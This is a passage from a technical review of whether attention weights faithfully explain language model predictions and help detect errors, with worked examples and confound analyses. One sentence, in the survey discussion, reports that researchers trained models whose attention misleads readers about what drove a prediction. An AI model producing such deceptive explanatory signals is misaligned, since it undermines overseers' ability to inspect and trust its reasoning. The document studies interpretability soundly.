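Here $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart two sets of attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the training rewards different attention. With $\lambda = 0$, the new models were trained only to copy the original predictions, and their attention stayed close to the original, at average Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.04 to 0.10. With moderate values of $\lambda$, the divergence rose to between 0.41 and 0.51, while the predictions moved by only 0.01 to 0.04 and F1 scores stayed about the same. Raising the divergence further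 usually hurt performance. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.65, but on SST a similar divergence did very little harm.

Whole models can therefore have quite different attention weights and still make nearly the same predictions, although the alternatives are less extreme than those found by searching over individual texts. The alternative models' weights also mostly worked poorly in the simple classifier, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights. Anaemia was the exception, perhaps because a few telltale words in the records made it hard to find useless weights.

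Wiegreffe and Pinter consider retraining a model a stronger test than changing its attention weights after training. An ordinary model computes the weights for every text with one learned rule, and the rest of the model is trained together with that rule. Jain and Wallace bypassed the rule and picked new weights for each text separately. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained model would produce them, and the output layer may never have been trained on anything like them. A retrained model has to produce its unusual weights with a single rule that also works on new texts.

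However, retraining tests a different model, although one that computes its own attention weights. The two models can reach the same prediction by different routes, and each model's attention may be faithful to its own route. Altering the attention weights tests the original model and shows that its output layer often gives the same answer whichever words get the weight, but the altered weights are artificial.

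### The premises in dispute

The argument from altered weights assumes that an explanation has to be unique. An earlier version of *Attention is not Explanation* argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the verdict on the film. The final version more cautiously says that the original weights don't provide a unique explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers one explanation, not the only one. They add that several explanations can coexist if they only have to be plausible, but accept that requiring uniqueness has some value if explanations are meant to be faithful.

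An explanation shouldn't have to be unique when the text contains redundant evidence. The film review calls the film a waste of time and also suggests that it is for five-year-olds. If either remark would be enough for a negative verdict, highlighting only one is incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight both, but some researchers accept a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that apply to a legal case, treats attention as a useful partial explanation and checks it by removing the most-attended sentences. If the prediction then changes, that is better evidence that those sentences mattered than the attention weights themselves.

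A second premise is that a good explanation should agree with gradients. *Order in the Court* (Neely and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with five established explanation methods, some of them based on gradients. According to Bibal and colleagues, the methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement between methods should not be a criterion. If established methods disagree with one another, attention's disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention as an explanation. In the recurrent models, however, average agreement between gradients and leave-one-out was 0.20 to 0.25 higher than attention's agreement with either, so attention does seem to have differed more than the other two did.

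Kendall's $\tau$ also gives a lot of weight to unimportant words. A 179-word review contains 15,931 pairs of words, and in 89 per cent of them neither word is among the ten most important. Two rankings could agree perfectly about the top ten and still have a low $\tau$. The removal tests avoid this problem because they start at the top of the ranking.

Finally, the tests may have used tasks in which attention hardly matters. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that altering attention did much more damage when a model handled two texts, as in translation, than when it classified one, and that attention agreed with other importance measures in the two-text tasks. The correlation table doesn't fully fit these findings, since the question-answering tasks also involve two texts but have some of the lowest correlations. Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter note that the CNN questions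 were among the tasks where it was hardest to shuffle attention without changing the answer. Attention can evidently be essential to a task and still rank words differently from gradients.

Grimsley and colleagues, whom the survey also discusses, object more generally that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping everything else in the network the same. This seems too strong for the 2019 classifiers, where the researchers did hold the word vectors fixed. The objection applies better to models with many layers, where changing attention in one layer changes the vectors that enter the next.

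In their survey, Bibal and colleagues find that the studies differ so much in their tasks and models that their results are hard to combine, and they consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. Among other approaches, they favour training attention to match the words that people mark as important. This should make the explanations more plausible, and it sometimes makes the model more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model relies on those words. They also report that researchers have trained models whose attention misleads readers about the words behind a prediction.

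### Measuring the influence of the input directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers in the debate, the goal is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually to help someone developing the model. Input-attribution methods, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, were designed for that goal.

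The simplest way to score a word's importance is the gradient, but it measures how sensitive the output is to the word, not how much the word contributed. For example, suppose a model computes $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to the first input. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.3 and 2, so the second input contributed far more. Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is very confident. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one. Other methods pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, or blank out a word and measure the effect.

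These methods usually cover the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in it. They also take little compute (gradients need only one additional backward pass through the model), so convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead. Bastings and Filippova add that it is odd to judge attention by comparing it with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

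Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that input attribution has its own problems. Blanking out a word creates a text unlike those in the training data, so the output may change because the text is strange and not because the word was important. This resembles the objection to altered attention weights. Some attribution methods also give unreliable results, and no list of scores for single words can fully describe how a complicated model combines them. Bastings and Filippova still consider the role of attention worth studying, but they object to using attention as a shortcut for measuring the importance of words.

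### Tests on large language models

The 2019 figures don't transfer directly to modern language models. The classifiers had one attention weight per word, while a model such as LLaMA-2-7B has 1,024 heads, each with its own table of weights. Attention is also the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer. Serrano and Smith point out that their own test, which is based on changed decisions, suits a classifier with ten possible labels but is too crude for a model that chooses among many thousands of tokens.

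Attention became a worse guide to the original words when the encoder mixed information between them. The same is probably true of transformers, which do this mixing in every layer.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested what attention can do if researchers calibrate it against interventions. They wanted to predict how much less likely a response would become if they deleted part of the prompt. Averaging attention over all heads and layers was often quite inaccurate. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The influence of a passage $s$ is

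$$w_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell,h}\, A_{\ell,h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell,h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients $\theta$, the researchers deleted random parts of many prompts and measured how the probability of the response changed. After that, the method needed no further deletions, yet it predicted their effects about as well as methods that delete text anew for every example.

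A question about field goals in an American football game shows why the heads need different coefficients. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to the distances 27, 21 and 25, which the model then mentioned in its answer. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the game report.

AT2 is good evidence that a language model's attention weights contain information about what influences its output. It does not show that an ordinary attention heatmap is reliable, because AT2 needs the deletions to determine which heads to trust. Grad-ELLM, the method in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), also supplements attention. It uses gradients to estimate which parts of an attention block's output matter to the next token, and attention to estimate which earlier tokens supplied those parts.

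In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four models with up to 3 billion parameters, on the theory that such tokens help carry context forward. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Two of the models showed no significant benefit, one seemed to get worse, and one improved at short distances but lost about as much at longer ones.

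This suggests that more attention to a token doesn't automatically give it more useful influence, but the evidence is limited. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back and ran the two LLaMA models with just two random seeds each. They also changed every head at once, which could easily hide the effect of a few important ones.

The same paper also found that attention fell off faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and that the LLaMA model was worse at retrieving a name from 80 tokens back. It ranked the name above three distractors in 58.5 per cent of trials, against 84 per cent for OPT. This fits the idea that a model retrieves less when its attention falls off faster, although the paper presents the result as contradicting it. Two models are too few to establish the idea.

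*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found cases in which a model attended to the correct region of an image but described it incorrectly. Highlighting that region would show where the model attended, but it would not explain why the description was wrong.

### Why an error detector can work anyway

An explanation must correctly describe how the model produced a particular output. A detector only needs a measurement that tends to differ between right and wrong answers, even if what it measures has no effect on the answer. For example, a model's failure to recognise a name could lower one head's attention to the name and separately lead to a wrong answer. The low attention weight would then predict the error even if later layers ignored that head. In that case, raising the weight would not correct the answer, so the weight would fail a test of faithfulness but still help detect errors.

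Of the 2019 experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test comes closest to such a detector, because a separate classifier used another model's attention weights. On IMDB, these weights raised the simple classifier's F1 from 0.863 to 0.905, although learning them raised the recurrent model's own F1 only from 0.879 to 0.902. Attention weights can therefore help a separate classifier even when the model that produced them would do nearly as well without them.

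The training target also matters. AT2 and Lookback Lens both give each head a coefficient, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted AT2's coefficients to the effects of deleting text, while Chuang and colleagues fitted Lookback Lens's to labels of supported and unsupported text. A head could be useful for predicting the effects of deletion but not for detecting unsupported text, or the reverse. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that also distinguishes explaining an answer from detecting an error. Under this test, people who have seen a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. A high error score for an answer about Obama's birthplace doesn't help anyone predict what the model would answer about his wife's birthplace.

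A faithful explanation also doesn't have to reveal errors. Serrano and Smith didn't need to know whether their classifiers were right, because a model can have identifiable reasons for a wrong answer. A faithful heatmap could highlight "Obama" whether the model answered Honolulu or Chicago.

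## What an attention weight leaves out in a transformer

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments had a single attention layer, and its output fed almost directly into the prediction. A transformer has many attention layers with other blocks between them, so a large weight in one layer may have little effect on the answer. The effect also depends on the vector the token passes on, the other tokens that have already shaped that vector, what the head extracts from it, and how much of the computation bypasses attention.

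### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's contribution to the running total as a sum with one term for each token. Leaving out constant terms, it is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the running total at token $j$, $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, and $W_O$ transforms that vector before the model adds the result to the running total at position $i$. A token's contribution is its attention weight times its transformed vector, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of that product instead of the weight alone.

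Suppose that a head at the word "in" has these invented weights and two-number vectors:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.7 | (0.2, 0) | (0.14, 0) | 0.14 |
| Obama | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| born | 0.1 | (−3, 0) | (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 |
| in | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 |

The start token has seven times the weight of "Obama" but contributes less than a third as much. The length of a contribution is an incomplete measure too, because contributions can cancel each other, and a long one can point in a direction that no later layer uses. Here, "born" cancels the first number in the contribution from "Obama", so the contributions add up to (0.14, 0.5).

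Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, an older model that reads a passage in both directions and fills in missing words. BERT's heads gave large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the token contributed little, much like the attention sinks in newer models. The larger its weight, the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), but their weights were hardly any larger (0.06). The correction for length is modest for most words, since vector lengths typically differed from a head's average by 22 per cent.

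In a translation model, the researchers matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, then to the one with the largest contribution. Using contributions instead of weights lowered the error rate against human word alignments from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent in the best layer.

In large language models the evidence is mixed. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) found the same short vectors at the sinks of LLaMA2-7B-chat. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, found that weights and transformed vectors in Mistral-7B often peaked on different tokens. They used the product of the two to decide which stored tokens to discard when memory is short. With room for an average of 128 tokens per head, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.2 across 16 long-text tasks, compared with 43.1 for the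 best rival method and 49.5 with nothing discarded. But their method also compares tokens across heads and layers, which may account for part of the gain. *KVCompose* (2025) tried a similar weighting in another memory-saving method. The weighting helped Qwen models slightly in some settings but clearly hurt Llama-3.1-8B. Including the vectors measures what one head adds more accurately, but it doesn't always improve the choice of which tokens to keep.

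### Different weights with the same output

The value vectors also determine whether a head's output could have come from other weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if no other weights would produce the same head output. They proved that weights are generally not identifiable when the text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of length $d_v$, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, even if the weights must stay positive and sum to 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a 128-token text has at least 63 such ways.

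If four tokens have the value vectors (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), equal weights of 0.25 give the output (1, 1), and so do weights of 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. The attention entropy is 1.39 in the first case and 0.79 in the second, so a detector based on attention spread would score the two patterns differently, although the head's output is the same.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT, this removed a peak on the separator token in the middle layers. However, some of the remaining weights can be negative, so they no longer form a probability distribution. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that preserves the distribution.

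*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. The head must compute them from queries and keys, which can rule out many of the alternative weights, so the dimension of the key vectors also matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised much the same objection to weights that researchers altered by hand.

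### Attention to a position and attention to a word

An attention map labels each position with the word that appears there, but after the first layer the position also holds information from other words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input word influences each vector in BERT. A word's median share of the influence on its own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. At 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, another word had more influence than the position's own word.

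A simple linear mapping could still recover 93 per cent of the original words from the last layer's vectors, so a position labelled "Obama" may be recognisable as "Obama" even when most of the influences on it come from other tokens. In a model with a causal mask, those can only be earlier tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the original words. Their best-known method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer into one table $W^{(\ell)}$ and mixes it with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the running total that each position keeps. It then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

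$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)} .$$

Suppose both layers of a two-layer model have the attention table from the original four-token example. Rollout then attributes 0.45 of the position "in" to the start token, 0.08 to "Obama", 0.12 to "born" and 0.36 to "in" itself. About a fifth of the share for "Obama" arrives through "born", a route that can't be seen in the last layer's weights.

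Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. Rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights. The first layer's raw weights nearly matched rollout at 0.69, as one would expect if weights become misleading only after the layers have mixed information from different words. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

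Rollout is poorly suited to language models that generate text. If all twelve layers of a model had the table from the example, rollout would give the start token 98.5 per cent of the credit at "in", because every layer passes more credit to the start token and the causal mask prevents any from returning to later tokens. Abnar and Zuidema, whose model had no causal mask, warned of this bias towards early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that, with a causal mask and no position signals, the context of every token converges on the first token as layers are added. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and measured how precisely it highlighted the relevant text in SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. Rollout scored 23.1, against 73.7 for a method that alters the attention to each part of the input and measures the effect.

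Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it only as a summary of the attention tables, not as a record of how the model's vectors change. Rollout ignores the value vectors, so it counts the full attention weight on a sink (a token that receives a large share of the attention) even if that token contributes almost nothing to the output.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

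Attention weights show where information comes from, but not why the head looked there or what it took. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate these questions by splitting each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit computes the scores, and the output-value circuit determines what an attended token adds:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{content moved from } j = W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

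Two heads could have the same attention map, each giving "Obama" a weight of 0.3, while one copies the name and the other extracts the birthplace.

The query-key circuit can also depend on what an earlier head wrote. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The last position attends to "Sally", and the model predicts that name. The weight correctly shows where the name came from, but the head attended there only because an earlier head had recorded at that position that the previous word was "Aunt".

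Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to read such matches in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They use sparse autoencoders to write each vector as a sum of meaningful directions called features. If the vector at position $i$ is roughly $\sum_m \alpha_m u_m$ and the vector at $j$ is roughly $\sum_n \beta_n u_n$, the score before scaling is roughly

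$$\sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m \beta_n\; u_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_n .$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

In another of their examples, which bears directly on error detection, they asked the model either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from yes to no. Strong attention to the subject can therefore be a sign in one head that the statement fits the subject, and in another head that it doesn't. This could be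 one reason trained detectors such as Lookback Lens give some heads positive coefficients and others negative ones.

### What bypasses attention

Each position also keeps its own running total, to which attention only adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much this matters in BERT. They compared the length of what a position receives from other tokens with the length of what it keeps of its own:

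| What the measure includes | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85% |
| Weights, with half the total assigned to the position itself, as in rollout | 49% |
| Weights, value vectors and the actual running total | 22% |
| All of these and the normalisation that follows | 19% |

Rollout's even split therefore gives other tokens more than twice their measured share. Small changes still accumulate across layers. If a position kept 81 per cent of its own content in each of twelve layers, about 8 per cent would remain, not far from Brunner and colleagues' 10.7 per cent. The agreement is only rough, because their method attributed more than two-thirds of the influence to other words after the first layer.

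BERT may also preserve more of each input word than a generative model does. Most of the words BERT receives are already correct, so it mainly has to reproduce them, whereas a generative model must predict a different token at every position.

All of these measures leave out the feedforward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to Elhage and colleagues. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, these blocks add the facts about a subject that attention later collects. If such a block fails to add Obama's birthplace, a head could attend to "Obama" just as strongly and retrieve nothing useful.

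### Behaviours spread across heads

An individual head may not be the right unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for attention features, meaning single behaviours that a model might spread over several heads. They trained a substitute for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each able to combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. A related test on two layers suggested that some behaviours also extend across layers.

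One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. An unusual item in the text is different from a gap in the model's knowledge, but a reader could easily mistake this feature for a sign of uncertainty.

The researchers present these results as preliminary. Their substitute reuses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can show what information moves and between which positions, but not why the model attends to those positions. They regard explaining this as the main unsolved problem.

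### One head across ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining what an attention head does across a wide range of text. They conclude that a head's behaviour across that range rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One of the heads the researchers studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended mostly between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one was not. In 98 per cent of cases, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This was because the head's query-key circuit suppressed attention between things that belong together. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine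 similarity of −0.47, and was neutral towards other cities, at 0.01.

In ordinary text the pattern was much less tidy. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The word itself doesn't explain the weight, but an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity, so the later head was again linking two things that didn't match. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other African countries was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia but far below 0.87, so mismatch is evidently only part of the explanation. Luger and colleagues say they have found only part of what the head does.

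Suppose a researcher had tested this head only on geography questions. Wrong answers would often pair a city with the wrong country, so strong attention between the two might predict errors well. The researcher could reasonably call the head "uncertainty-aware", but it would show the same attention pattern on a true sentence that mentioned a foreign city, and it would probably be useless for chemistry questions.

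A test of a second head could easily mislead in the same way. Earlier work had identified the head as measuring line width, but it also linked the pieces of split words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The link between year tokens was strong only for years up to 1986. In a test on birth years, the head's attention would drop for anyone born after 1986, and a researcher might mistake the drop for uncertainty about younger people.

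What an attention head does on one task can also be one instance of a broader role. A head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to copy relevant content in many kinds of text, including dialogue. Testing a head only on the original task can't show whether it has one broad role or several unrelated ones.

The same caution applies to the "uncertainty-aware" heads that RAUQ selects. Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on several kinds of task can show only that the heads' attention helps predict errors, not that the heads respond to uncertainty itself, as the name implies. To support that claim, researchers would need to examine the heads in ordinary text, including passages where the model is confident and something else changes.

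### Costs and remaining gaps

Attention weights are a by-product of running the model, and measuring the transformed vectors takes only a little more computation. Explaining a score through features takes far more work. Kamath and colleagues had to train a sparse autoencoder for every layer, and HeadVis uses a dictionary of 10 million features. Researchers must then interpret the feature pairs and test their interpretation by changing the model's internal vectors. Franco and Crovella (2025) take a related approach in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They look for small signals within token vectors that cause a later head to attend to those tokens.

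Even the compute-intensive tools explain attention scores better than they explain attention weights. Weights are shares of a fixed total, so a head may attend to "Obama" mainly because every other token scored low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such cases. Some heads may also match so many kinds of content that no short list of features describes them. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed example of a behaviour spread over several heads in a real language model, despite the indirect evidence from 2025.

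The features also miss part of every vector. Kamath and colleagues asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attended to 1945 because the tokens there carried a "correct answer" feature, and when the researchers moved that feature to another option, the model chose that option instead. But they could not fully trace how 1945 had acquired the feature, because much of the relevant information lay in the part of the vectors their features missed. Tracing that step would show whether the model had recalled the date or guessed it.

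## Length, topic and other causes of misleading correlations

Tracing a head's behaviour through its features takes a lot of work, but some rival explanations of an attention signal are easy to test. The simplest is answer length. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, any measure that changes with length will predict errors, even if it doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. Topic, answer format and the way researchers label errors can create misleading correlations in the same way.

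### How length moves attention measures

Consider a head that follows one fixed rule, which is to attend evenly to every token so far. At position $i$ it gives each token a weight of $1/i$. In a text of $T$ tokens, the first token's sink score and the head's average attention entropy are then

$$s_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1}{i}, \qquad \bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln i .$$

As the text grows from 10 tokens to 100, the sink score falls from 0.29 to 0.05 and the entropy rises from 1.51 to 3.64. A detector would record a much weaker sink and much wider attention, even though the head applies the same rule.

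Divergence from uniform attention stays at 0 for this head, so it may look like a safer measure. But it has the same problem with a head that always puts all its attention on the first token:

| Measure | Even attention, 10 tokens | Even attention, 100 tokens | All on first token, 10 tokens | All on first token, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token's sink score | 0.29 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
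| Average entropy | 1.51 | 3.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Average divergence from uniform | 0 | 0 | 1.51 | 3.64 |

Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't solve this either, because no single correction for length works for every kind of head. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over four tokens has 60 per cent of the maximum entropy in a row of 10 tokens and 30 per cent in a row of 100. The lookback ratio is 0.5 at any length if attention is even. But if a head always gives half its attention to a 100-token article and half to the generated text, its ratio rises from 0.09 after 10 generated tokens to 0.5 after 100.

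AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the answers, so a measure that always rises with length has the same AUROC as length. Suppose the wrong answer is longer in 70 per cent of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the right answer is longer in the rest. If the prompts are equally long, the entropy of the evenly attending head has an AUROC of 0.70, although its only information about the answers is their length.

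### How length affects the labels

Length can also determine which answers count as errors. Many studies use ROUGE-L to measure an answer's word overlap with a reference answer, and label anything below 0.3 as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with labels from a language model judge. The test covered about 11,600 questions from three datasets, answered by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

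If the reference is a single word and an answer of $k$ words contains it, the ROUGE-L score is $2/(k+1)$. An answer of six or more words therefore counts as wrong even when it is right. In one of the paper's examples, a twelve-word sentence that correctly says *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813 scores 0.15. The answer "23 episodes", when the correct number is 24, scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

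Mistral answered only 7.8 per cent of the questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, correctly according to word overlap, but 39.0 per cent according to the judge. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.93 with the word-overlap labels and 0.63 with the judge's labels. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.85 with the word-overlap labels to 0.58 with the judge's. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9 per cent because it divides the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31 per cent of the starting score, but it removed about three-quarters of perplexity's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

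The researchers also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which lengthened the answers without changing their facts. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised a detector's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 under the word-overlap labels.

The judge's labels are better than ROUGE's, though imperfect. On 200 answers, agreement with three human annotators was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. The researchers picked answers on which the judge and ROUGE often disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random sample.

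Length was still a fairly good detector with the judge's labels. When the prompt included five sample questions and answers, the length of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Averaging the lengths of ten sampled answers raised this to 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of the ten answers.

None of the detectors in this study used attention weights. One of them, LogDet, comes from the same paper as the Attention Score, but it measures the covariance of the model's internal vectors. The study gives strong reason to suspect that length affects any detector's scores, but it provides no direct evidence about attention.

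### The Attention Score and token count

That evidence comes from Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They tested 46 measures of uncertainty, along with the number of tokens in the answer, on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. What counts as an error differs across the four datasets. In RAGTruth, people marked statements that a supplied text doesn't support. A judge model checked the short factual answers in PreciseWikiQA and the long ones in LongWiki against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal contains questions about invented things, and the model makes an error if it answers as though they exist.

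They used LM-Polygraph's version of the Attention Score, which is a sum over tokens and not an average. For the evenly attending head, the resulting uncertainty is about 15 for a text of 10 tokens and 364 for one of 100. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Dataset | Attention Score | Token count | Probability of whole answer | Perplexity | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
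| PreciseWikiQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LongWiki | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The Attention Score is within 0.02 of the token count on every dataset. The two also rank individual answers in a fairly similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.61.

LongWiki is the most revealing dataset because Llama-2-13B's answers hardly varied in length. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and more than 99 per cent of the model's answers reached the cap. The Attention Score did no better than guessing there, but the dataset is hard for every method, and the best ones had an average AUROC of only 0.65. On questions about invented things, the Attention Score and the token count both had an AUROC of 0.87 for the same model, probably because a model writes less when it rejects the question than when it treats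 the invented thing as real.

Averaging scores over tokens instead of adding them up doesn't necessarily remove the effect of length. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.63, but perplexity, which adjusts for length, had 0.35, well below chance. Longer texts contained more errors, and their words may also have been easier to predict, which would lower their perplexity.

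### Comparing answers of similar length

In RAGTruth, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's responses contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Length alone could produce this difference, even if the model was equally reliable when it wrote more. If every sentence had a 10 per cent chance of containing an unsupported statement, a response of three sentences would have a 27 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a response of 18 sentences an 85 per cent chance.

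One control is to divide the responses into groups of similar length and compute the AUROC within each. Agnimo and colleagues did this by splitting the RAGTruth responses into fifths. Within the fifths, the AUROC of the token count itself fell to an average of 0.54 to 0.57, so the grouping removed most of the length effect. For Llama-2-13B, the AUROC of the Attention Score ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the fifths and tended to be higher for longer responses. There was no such trend for Mistral.

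The 0.77 suggests that the Attention Score sometimes carries information beyond the answer's length. But if it comes from the longest fifth, it rests on only about 60 error-free responses. The score also includes the prompt, which averages about 700 tokens in RAGTruth, and the strata don't hold prompt length fixed. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data, so prompt length could partly indicate the task.

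Another control is partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities are related when a third is held constant:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} .$$

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, checked whether answer length affects first-token confidence, a detector that measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are at the first meaningful token of the answer. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA and TriviaQA. Longer answers tended to have lower confidence, with correlations of −0.11 to −0.25. With correctness held constant, the correlations on PopQA shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04, so length hardly mattered there. On TriviaQA they shrank less, and two of the models still had correlations of −0.17 and −0.18.

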